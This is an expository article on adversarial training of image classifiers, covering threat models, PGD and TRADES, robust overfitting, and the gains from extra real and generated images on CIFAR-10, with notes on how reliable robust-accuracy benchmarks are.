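# Adversarial training with extra or synthetic data, and how reliable robust accuracy benchmarks are

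## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. With images, the change is usually too small for a person to notice, so a photograph still shows a horse but the network labels it a deer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but could not reconcile it with how well those networks did on new images. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number.

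Many defences followed, but most failed against attacks designed specifically for them. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had yet defeated. Adversarial training attacks the training images at each step, using the current version of the model, and then trains the model on the results. Its largest gains since 2019 have come from more training data, first real images and then generated ones. Each gain is a difference between two accuracy figures measured under attack, so it depends on the attacks used.

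### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. Croce and Hein define the threat model using an original image x, a distance d and a budget ε (epsilon). The attacker may submit any image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε whose pixel values stay in the valid range from 0 to 1. If the classifier labels z incorrectly, z is an adversarial example. The usual benchmarks also assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its weights.

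Two distances are most commonly used to limit how much an attacker can change an image. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single value moves, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, about 3% of the range. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the summed squares. An l2 budget of 0.5 limits the total change, which the attacker may concentrate in one value or spread over thousands. Each of these budgets allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness figure for one norm cannot replace a figure for the other. For example, an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget.

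Nearly all the results concern three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, and 50,000 of them (5,000 per class) are for training. CIFAR-100 has the same format and number of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. ImageNet, in the version that benchmarks use, has about 1.3 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public ranking of that name, fixes the budgets at 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for both CIFAR datasets, and at 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet. Some papers, including *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), write the l2 budget as 128/255, which is 0.502. The field settled on these budgets on the assumption that no change within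 them alters what the picture shows.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. The threat model also allows no change at all, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

### A small example by hand

For example, a linear classifier might have three inputs with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and output "yes" when the weighted sum is positive. For the input (0.30, 0.60, 0.20), the sum is 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.10, so the output is "yes" with a margin of 0.10.

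An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, or 0.0314, moves each input by the full budget in whichever direction lowers the sum: the first and third down, the second up. Each move costs the classifier ε times the size of that weight, and the total loss is ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

0.0314 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.0314 × 3.5 = 0.110

The sum falls from 0.10 to about −0.01 and the label flips, although no input has moved by more than about 3% of the range. With an l2 budget of the same size, ε = 0.0314, the attacker could reduce the sum by at most ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, which is 0.0314 × 2.29 = 0.072, so the label would not change.

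Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can move by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. For 3,072 inputs and an average weight of only 0.01, a budget of 8/255 can move the score by 0.96. Random noise of the same size moves it far less because the contributions from different inputs mostly cancel. They tested the worst-case change on a linear model (logistic regression) that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With a large budget of 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% on the ordinary digits to 99% on the attacked ones.

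The worst direction for a deep network can't be read directly from its weights, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives a local approximation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues adds ε times the sign of that gradient to the image in a single step. They took its success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on that explanation. It tested the key assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece of the network's function, and found that they do not. Moving in the FGSM direction also crosses more linear pieces than moving in a random direction. The hand calculation, which is exact for linear models, is therefore only a guide for deeper networks.

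### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Let θ be the network's weights, L the loss, S the set of allowed changes δ, and E the average over images x with labels y. The aim is

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change to an image that increases the loss most. The outer minimization is the defender's task of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss were small at the true inner maximum for every image, no allowed attack could succeed.

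One training step starts with a batch of images. For each image the attack picks a random starting point inside the budget and then repeats the update of projected gradient descent (PGD):

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π [ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back inside the budget if a step takes it outside. In l-infinity, the projection clips each pixel value to its allowed range. For example, a pixel value that was originally 0.500 may range from 0.469 to 0.531. If the attack has pushed it to 0.529, another step of 2/255 would take it to 0.537, and the projection sets it to 0.531. In l2, the projection shortens the whole change to length ε. A common recipe uses ten steps of 2/255. Together they can move a pixel value by 20/255, which is more than the 16/255 width of its allowed range,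 so the attack can get from any random start to any corner of the allowed region.

Then comes the weight update. The attacked images x′ replace the originals, keep their correct labels, and go through an ordinary step of gradient descent, with learning rate η and the loss averaged over the batch:

θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L(θ, x′, y)

It is not obvious that this is legitimate, since the worst change itself depends on θ and the update treats it as fixed. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the inner maximum does give a direction that lowers the outer objective. Strictly, the theorem does not apply: these networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Their case is partly empirical, then. The loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training. (Test images are another matter, because of what the field calls robust overfitting.)

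The quality of the inner attack matters a good deal. When they trained with single-step FGSM at large budgets, the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of changes FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. PGD looked dependable. They started it from 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better.

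Network size also affects robustness. An ordinary decision boundary has to separate points, whereas a robust one has to go around a small box surrounding each point, which takes a more complicated shape. Under PGD training, the smallest networks in their experiments predicted the same class for every input. Much of the later work uses wide residual networks. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) labels these WRN-n-k, where n is the number of convolutional layers and k is the width as a multiple of the original design's. WRN-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, according to *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019), and WRN-70-16 has 267 million. Gowal and colleagues trained both on CIFAR-10 without extra data. At 8/255, WRN-28-10 reached 54.4% robust accuracy and WRN-70-16 reached 57.1%, compared with 50.6% for the much smaller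 ResNet-18.

### TRADES and its weight

The objective of Mądry and colleagues trains only on attacked images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts: images that the model gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

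L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, f(x) and f(x′) are the class probabilities for the clean and attacked images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ more. The attack inside TRADES therefore searches for the change to the image that most alters the prediction, regardless of the label. It must start from a slightly noisy copy of x, because at x itself the divergence and its gradient are both zero.

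The weight β sets how much clean accuracy to give up for stability under attack. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ, while later papers, including *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), use β. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only about six points of robust accuracy, to reach 50.6%, and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points, to 81.7%.

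It is less clear why clean and robust accuracy should trade off at all. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the correct label alternates along a line in intervals of width ε. A perfect classifier is 100% accurate on clean points but 0% robust, while one that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both. This proves that the two goals can conflict, but it does not explain the results on CIFAR-10, because the true label in the example changes within the attacker's budget, and the standard image budgets assume that this does not happen.

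### The price of ten attack steps

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient. Ten steps plus the weight update make eleven such rounds, compared with one in ordinary training, which is why the rule of thumb is that adversarial training takes about ten times as much compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise count for TRADES, using one forward pass as the unit.

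An ordinary training step takes about 3 units of compute, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Each attack step needs a forward pass and a backward pass that computes the gradient only for the image. That backward pass takes about 1 unit, so ten attack steps take 20. One more forward pass gives the clean prediction for comparison. The final TRADES loss then takes 6 units, for forward and backward passes on both the clean and the attacked batch. The total is 27 units, nine times that of an ordinary step. This multiplier applies to every additional training image a model processes, so extra data adds a lot of compute even when the images themselves are free.

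### Why a measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy covers every allowed change to an image, and there are too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead estimate it by attacking each test image and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a stronger attack may succeed on images where the first one failed. The measured robust accuracy is therefore equal to or higher than the true one.

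How far measured robust accuracy exceeds true robust accuracy depends on the attack. The following figures are all for one TRADES network, trained on CIFAR-10 with β = 6 and attacked at an l-infinity budget of 0.031. C&W and DeepFool are older gradient attacks, and AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that is now the standard test.

| Attack | Accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 84.92% | Zhang and colleagues |
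| C&W | 81.24% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepFool | 61.38% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% | Zhang and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | Croce and Hein |

Someone who had run only C&W could have reported a nearly invulnerable model. In the two PGD rows, fifty times as many steps lowered the figure by only 0.18 points, which looks like convergence, but a more varied set of attacks then lowered it by another 3.35. A plateau under one attack shows only that this attack has stopped making progress, and the true figure may be lower. Croce and Hein's results also count against the conjecture that gradient attacks could not do significantly better than PGD. Their attacks lowered the reported robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues from 47.04% to 44.04%, and one of their gradient attacks alone lowered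 it to 44.28%. The three-point drop is as large as many of the improvements that papers on new defences report.

Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for individual images, that no allowed change can alter the predicted label. This bound is often far below the true value. For one model of handwritten digits in Croce and Hein's survey, however, the certified lower bound of 93.32% is close to the upper bound of 93.96% found by attacks.

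## Why extra data helps, and the first gains from extra real images

By 2018, adversarial training could make a network robust on its training images, but only about half of that robustness carried over to new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network that classified nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack. On test images, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%. They suspected that 50,000 training images may be too few to learn robustness from. They could not prove this for photographs, but they proved that for much simpler data, robust accuracy can require far more examples than clean accuracy.

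### Two clouds of points

In their simple data, each example x is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1, both equally likely. The examples of class +1 form a cloud around a centre θ*, and those of class −1 form a cloud around −θ*:

x = y · θ* + σ · g

Here g is random noise from a standard normal distribution, drawn separately for each coordinate, and σ sets its size. The centre θ* has length √d, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4), which in high dimensions is much larger than a typical entry. A classifier can still succeed by combining weak evidence from all the coordinates.

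A single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result, w = y · x, as the weights of a linear classifier. When this classifier scores a new example of class +1, the two copies of θ* contribute d to the score, and the noise contributes a random amount of typical size σ²√d. If σ is a small constant times d^(1/4), the noise is a small fraction of d, so the sign of the score is almost always right.

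Robustness is harder because noise makes the weights larger. As in the hand calculation for a linear classifier, an l-infinity attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Weights copied from one noisy example are mostly noise, with a typical size of σ instead of 1, so the attacker can lower the score by an amount proportional to εσd. In high dimensions, this exceeds the signal, which is d. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n, and the classifier becomes robust once n reaches the order of ε²√d.

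For example, let d = 10,000, let every entry of θ* be +1 or −1, and let σ = 5. A classifier with weights from one example gives new examples of class +1 an average score of 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare. An attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower the score by about 10,200, which makes the classifier fail on roughly half of all examples. If the learner averages four examples, the attacker can lower the score by only about 5,400, and mistakes are rare again. With d = 1,000,000 and σ = 15.8, one example still gives excellent clean accuracy, but the same protection against the attacker requires 40 examples.

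Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can manage with much less data. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer. This holds no matter what kind of classifier the algorithm produces or how much computing power it has.

The proof treats θ* as random, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, all a learner can know about a new example of class +1 is that it follows a Gaussian distribution centred on an estimate z. For class −1, the distribution has the same shape but is centred on −z. When the examples are few and noisy, the entries of z are small. If none is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every example of class +1 and add z to every example of class −1. The two distributions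 are then identical, so the attacked examples carry no information about their labels and any classifier gets half of them wrong. A typical entry of z has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d entries is about √(2 log d) times bigger, which is why the bound contains a logarithm. The same shift works against every learning algorithm, so even this toy problem has adversarial examples that transfer between classifiers.

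The theorem describes how the need for data grows with dimension, but it does not predict how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need. The amount also depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples whose coordinates are all exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of these values undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one training example is again enough for robust accuracy. The handwritten digits of MNIST are almost purely black and white, and adding a rounding layer let networks become robust on them with far fewer images. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The best direct evidence from photographs came from SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number images. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on subsets of increasing size, clean accuracy levelled off with significantly fewer images than robust accuracy did.

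### When more data can hurt

The theorem is about accuracy under attack. Two later papers studied how the size of the training set affects an adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered data, or clean accuracy, and their results were less encouraging. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proved that more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and an ordinary one. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) studied the robust model's clean accuracy itself and found that more data can "help, double descend, or hurt", in the words of its subtitle. Double descent means that the error falls, rises for a while and then falls again.

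Extra data can lower clean accuracy when a feature's average is smaller than the change an attacker can make to it. Suppose a coordinate averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and the attacker's budget is 0.25. The coordinate is useful on unaltered data, but the attacker can reverse its sign, so a robust classifier should give it no weight. With few examples, the estimated average may exceed 0.25 by chance, and training then keeps the coordinate. With many examples, the estimate settles near 0.1, training discards the coordinate, and clean accuracy falls. Schmidt and colleagues' upper bound assumes a budget of at most 0.25 and class averages of typical size 1, so most coordinates are worth keeping. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 seems closer to their case, since extra images have raised both clean and robust accuracy.

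### Robust overfitting

The gap between training and test images also changes during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, followed both sets through long runs. In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can, because results on test images rarely get worse. Under adversarial training they did get worse. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate. (An epoch is one pass through the training set.) From then on the loss on attacked training images kept falling, but robust accuracy on attacked test images fell too, and ended at 48.6%. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried:

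| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but also lowered the peak. Changing the network's size did not prevent the decline either. Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights and altering the training images in several ways, but none of these methods, used alone, did better than stopping early.

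Early stopping means setting aside some labelled images as a validation set, testing the network on attacked versions of them at intervals during training, and keeping the version of the network that does best. The peaks in the table are slightly too high because Rice and colleagues picked them on the test images. Plain PGD training with early stopping matched the 56.6% robust accuracy that TRADES had reported against a PGD attack. The TRADES result also depended on an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES, its robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4% when training continued to the end. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all recent algorithmic gains.

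That conclusion was a little too strong. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) gave both methods early stopping and tested them with a stronger mixture of attacks. TRADES reached 51.9% and plain adversarial training reached 50.8%.

They also found a second remedy, weight averaging. The trainer keeps a second copy θ′ of the network's weights θ and updates it after every step:

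θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

With τ = 0.995, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current weights at each step, so it is a running average over roughly the last few hundred steps. Only the copy is used as the final model. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 52.1%, and the copy stayed at its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less. One proposed explanation is that averaging finds flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights matter less, but Gowal and colleagues' experiments do not settle this.

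### Half a million images without labels

If the problem is a shortage of data, more photographs should help, but labelling them costs money. In 2019 several groups found a way to train on unlabelled images instead. The second term of TRADES uses no label, so training can apply it to these images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reached the same conclusion by similarly splitting the robust error into accuracy and stability. Najafi and colleagues worked on a related method that gives uncertain images soft labels.

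Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, went looking for new images in 80 Million Tiny Images. This collection holds 79.3 million colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which its makers gathered by typing keywords into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. Most of the other pictures show nothing from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the keywords are a poor guide, so the method, robust self-training, starts with a search:

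1. Train a selection network to sort images into eleven groups: the ten CIFAR-10 classes and "none of these". For the eleventh group, Carmon and colleagues used a million random images from the collection with keywords that do not occur in CIFAR-10. The network could tell CIFAR-10 images from the rest with 93.8% accuracy.
2. Remove every candidate that resembles a CIFAR-10 test image, so that no test image leaks into training. They removed anything within an l2 distance of 2000/255, or about 7.8, of a test image. This is a generous margin, and it left 65.8 million of the 79.3 million images.
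3. For each class, take the 50,000 images that the selection network assigns to it with the highest confidence. This gives 500,000 new images, ten times the size of the original training set.
4. Give each new image a pseudo-label. The labels came from an ordinary, non-robust WRN-28-10, which had trained on CIFAR-10 alone and had 96.0% clean accuracy.
5. Train a new WRN-28-10 with TRADES (β = 6) on batches that are half original images and half new ones.

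The selection was far from perfect, and many of the supposed images of frogs and deer showed neither animal. Nevertheless, robust accuracy against the strongest attack tried was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. AutoAttack later lowered the two robust accuracies to 59.5% and 53.1%, which reduced the gain from 7.1 to 6.4 points. The extra images improved robustness only when used in adversarial training. A network trained normally on the same half million images had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

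Altering the original images helped much less than adding new ones. Cutout, which masks part of each image, raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 51.2% in a setup without early stopping, and AutoAugment, a set of learned distortions, did not raise it.

Pseudo-labels work here because an ordinary classifier is already accurate on unaltered images, even though it isn't robust. To measure the effect of labelling errors, Carmon and colleagues trained on SVHN's 531,000 extra images with either pseudo-labels or the true labels. At a budget of 4/255, training on only the 73,000 core images gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images raised this to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) likewise found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number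 of labelled images. Their network, also trained with extra images from Tiny Images, beat the previous best CIFAR-10 result by 4 points.

The two-cloud data helps explain this tolerance of errors. When the learner averages examples multiplied by their pseudo-labels, wrong labels shrink the signal without changing its direction, and the noise still averages out as examples are added. Carmon and colleagues proved that in this setting, given enough unlabelled examples, the number of labels needed for good clean accuracy is also enough for high robust accuracy. Irrelevant examples do more harm than wrong labels. If only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples belongs to either class, the total required grows by a factor of 1/α², so a collection that is half irrelevant has to be four times as large.

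Irrelevant data did less harm in experiments on real images. Carmon and colleagues mixed their selected images with random ones from Tiny Images, keeping the total at 500,000. A mixture with 80% selected images did about as well as the full selection, and one with 50% still gave a noticeable gain. Random images alone gave almost no gain, which suggests that the benefit comes from new images of relevant subjects rather than from volume alone.

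They were more cautious about how the gain depends on the number of extra images. The first 100,000 gave roughly half the gain of all 500,000, which looks like diminishing returns. But they had not tuned training for each amount, and one network trained with 40,000 extra images did worse than the baseline.

The extra images also reduced robust overfitting. Carmon and colleagues saw robust accuracy decline late in training without them, but not with them. Gowal and colleagues later found that overfitting still occurred with longer training. With 500,000 extra images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered robust accuracy from 58.4% to 57.0%. Removing most of the effect took much larger sets of generated images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that the best network appeared at the end of training with 20 million generated images, but before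 epoch 90 of 400 without them.

### Separating data from everything else

Networks trained with extra data often also differ from their predecessors in size and training recipe, so a higher score does not show how much the data helped. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to separate these effects. They started from a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training and changed one thing at a time, with and without the 500,000 extra images from Carmon and colleagues. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using AutoAttack's gradient attacks combined with MultiTargeted, another strong attack.

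| Change to the baseline | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| TRADES loss | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| Larger network (WRN-46-20) | 53.24% | 61.14% |
| Weight averaging, τ = 0.995 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| SiLU activation | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| Labelled to unlabelled images 3:7 instead of 1:1 | – | 59.36% |

Repeated baseline runs varied by about a quarter of a point, so the smaller differences deserve little weight. No single change comes near the 7.6 points that the extra images add to the baseline.

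Network size had the largest effect after data, and depth mattered as well as width. A WRN-46-15 took about as long to train as the shallower, wider WRN-28-20 but was 0.7 to 1.0 points more robust. The activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, which puts a sharp corner in its graph, while SiLU is a smooth curve of similar shape. On CIFAR-10, two other smooth functions, ELU and Softplus, did no better than ReLU without extra data and worse with it, although earlier work on ImageNet had credited smoothness itself with improving robustness.

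The ratio of original to extra images in each batch, given in the last row of the table, controls how much each extra image counts. There are ten times as many extra images as originals, so when each batch is half and half, the network sees each extra image a tenth as often as each original. At 3:7 it sees each extra image almost a quarter as often, and robust accuracy rises by about a point. At 1:9 robust accuracy falls back to 58.1%. At 9:1 it is 51.8%, almost as low as without extra images.

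This ratio makes it harder to tell whether more images would have helped. Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection from Tiny Images with their own classifier and compared 200,000, 500,000 and one million images at a ratio of 1:1. Robust accuracy was 57.3%, 59.1% and 58.9%, respectively. They attributed the final drop to less relevant images, since a larger selection has to accept candidates with lower scores. But the drop of 0.23 points is no bigger than the variation between identical runs, and changing the ratio to 3:7 raised the million-image result by 1.3 points. The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish beyond 500,000 Tiny Images, but only weak evidence that adding more lowers robust accuracy.

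Finally, they combined the useful changes in a WRN-70-16. Its robust accuracy under the combined attacks was 65.87% with extra images and 57.14% without, a difference of 8.7 points. (AutoAttack alone gave 65.88% and 57.20%.) Clean accuracy was also higher with extra images, at 91.1% compared with 85.3%. The two runs used different learning-rate schedules, which may account for some of these gains. Extra images also raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 74.5% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 128/255, and from 30.0% to 36.9% on CIFAR-100 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

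The new network beat Carmon and colleagues' network by 6.4 points, but a WRN-70-16 trained on exactly their images also beat it, by 5.6 points. Most of the gain therefore came from a larger network and a better training recipe, and less than a point came from the new selection of images.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Gowal and colleagues published these results in October 2020. Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman had withdrawn the source of the images, their 80 Million Tiny Images collection, in the middle of that year. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had found racist and misogynistic slurs among its categories, with offensive pictures filed under them. The creators had copied the category names automatically from the nouns in WordNet, a large lexical database, without checking them. They considered it impractical to clean up so many tiny pictures by hand, and asked researchers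 to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection, but they remained in use because people had chosen and labelled their images by hand. The larger selections were harder to defend. Carmon and colleagues had put their 500,000 images online, so others could still train on them, but these images had been chosen automatically from the withdrawn collection. Researchers who followed the creators' request could not make a new selection either, and small differences in selection matter. On the WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues' images gave 0.8 points more than Carmon and colleagues' images. These researchers could therefore compare a new method fairly with the 57.20% network but not the 65.88% one. Generated images later avoided this problem, since a generative model can learn from the CIFAR-10 training set alone.

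## Training on images generated from the original training set

A generative model learns from a set of images and produces new ones that resemble them. After Tiny Images was withdrawn, such models offered another source of extra data. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal and colleagues trained generative models on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, generated up to 100 million new images and used them to reach 66.10% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best networks from 2020 had reached 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with extra real images. The result went against a common view in ordinary image classification that generated images were too similar to one another to train a better classifier than the originals could.

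### Three steps and a mixing factor

The method is robust self-training with a generator in place of the image search. The first step is to train two networks on the 50,000 images: the generator, which needs no labels, and an ordinary classifier with no robustness. The classifier here was a WRN-28-10 with 95.68% clean accuracy. In the second step, the generator produces images and the classifier gives each one a pseudo-label, until every class has 100,000 images and the whole set has a million. The last step is adversarial training of a new network on original and generated images together, with this objective:

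min over θ of α · E₁[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + (1 − α) · E₂[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, ŷ) ]

E₁ is the average over original images x with their true labels y, and E₂ is the average over generated images x with their pseudo-labels ŷ. The mixing factor α is the share of original images in each batch. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting α = 0 trains the network only on generated images. The formula uses the plain adversarial loss, but most of the experiments used TRADES with ten attack steps.

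A larger set of generated images does not by itself make training longer. A standard run lasts 400 epochs of 50,000 images each, counting both original and generated images, so the network processes 20 million images. At α = 0.3, it processes each original image 120 times and each of a million generated images 14 times. Without generated images, it processes each original 400 times.

Raising α makes the training images more realistic and their labels more reliable, but it also repeats the same 50,000 original images more often, so the best α depends on the generator. With the best generator tested, a WRN-28-10 reached 58.43% when trained on generated images alone, compared with 54.44% on the originals alone.

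### Blurry images that still help

Gowal and colleagues first tried a crude generator. For each class, they took the 5,000 training images and reduced each one from 3,072 values to 200 coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. They then drew random points from a Gaussian distribution with the same average and covariance as these coordinates, and converted the points back to pixels. The resulting pictures are extremely blurry, but they vary a lot.

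Adding a million of these generated images still raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10. The gain was largest, at 0.93 points, when 80% of each batch was original images. This is about as much as TRADES or weight averaging adds, but it is small given that ten repeated baseline runs had a spread of ±0.39 points and 80% was the best of several proportions. The gain seems unlikely to be a fluke, because every proportion of originals between 50% and 90% gave some improvement. Below 50%, robust accuracy fell.

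### When generated images could replace real ones

To explain why such poor images help, Gowal and colleagues asked when a network trained on generated images would be as robust as one trained on unlimited real ones. They used four conditions:

- The classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels is right about every realistic image.
- The generator produces each kind of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs in reality.
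- The generator never produces an image that lies within the attacker's budget of a realistic image but gets a different pseudo-label.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing among the generated ones, however small.

Their first proposition is that, for networks of limited size, accurate labels and a generator that perfectly matches the real image distribution are enough. The proof is short because training on generated images is then the same problem as training on real ones.

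Under the second proposition, a network with unlimited capacity can become robust on realistic images even if the generator does not match the real image distribution. The labels must be accurate, no labels may conflict within the budget, and the generated images must cover every kind of realistic image. If no labels conflict, the network can classify every generated image correctly under every allowed attack, including the realistic ones. It also learns to classify many unrealistic images, which takes no capacity away from the realistic ones when capacity is unlimited, whereas a small network has to divide its capacity between the two.

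This makes it plausible that blurry images can help a large network, but it doesn't fully explain the experiment. Images built from 200 coordinates cannot reproduce the fine detail of a photograph, so strictly speaking they fail the coverage condition. Both propositions also assume unlimited samples, and neither shows how large a network has to be.

To test what happens when the condition on labels fails, Gowal and colleagues swapped in less accurate classifiers. Pseudo-labels from one with only 74.47% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set still gave a WRN-28-10 58.15% robust accuracy and a WRN-70-16 59.83%, both above the 57.14% record without extra data. With the 95.68% classifier used in the main experiments, the same networks reached 60.73% and 63.58%. Raising labelling accuracy by 21 points therefore raised robust accuracy by only about three or four points.

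Testing the conditions on the generator is harder because nobody can draw unlimited samples from the true distribution of photographs. Gowal and colleagues therefore used the output of one generator, BigGAN, as the true distribution. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN images and blurry Gaussian images, then tested them on 10,000 new BigGAN images. When the training images closely matched the test images, networks of every size did well. When 99% of the training images were blurry, performance depended heavily on network size. As the researchers added BigGAN images from more of the ten classes to the remaining 1%, larger networks gained more from each increase in coverage. With all ten classes included, a WRN-70-16's robust accuracy was 17.37 points higher than a ResNet-18's.

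They did not test separately for generated images with conflicting labels, since such an image has the same effect as a wrong label. A generator is also unlikely to produce many of these images by chance, because even strong attacks that lack access to a network's gradients need thousands of attempts to find an adversarial example.

### Choosing among generators

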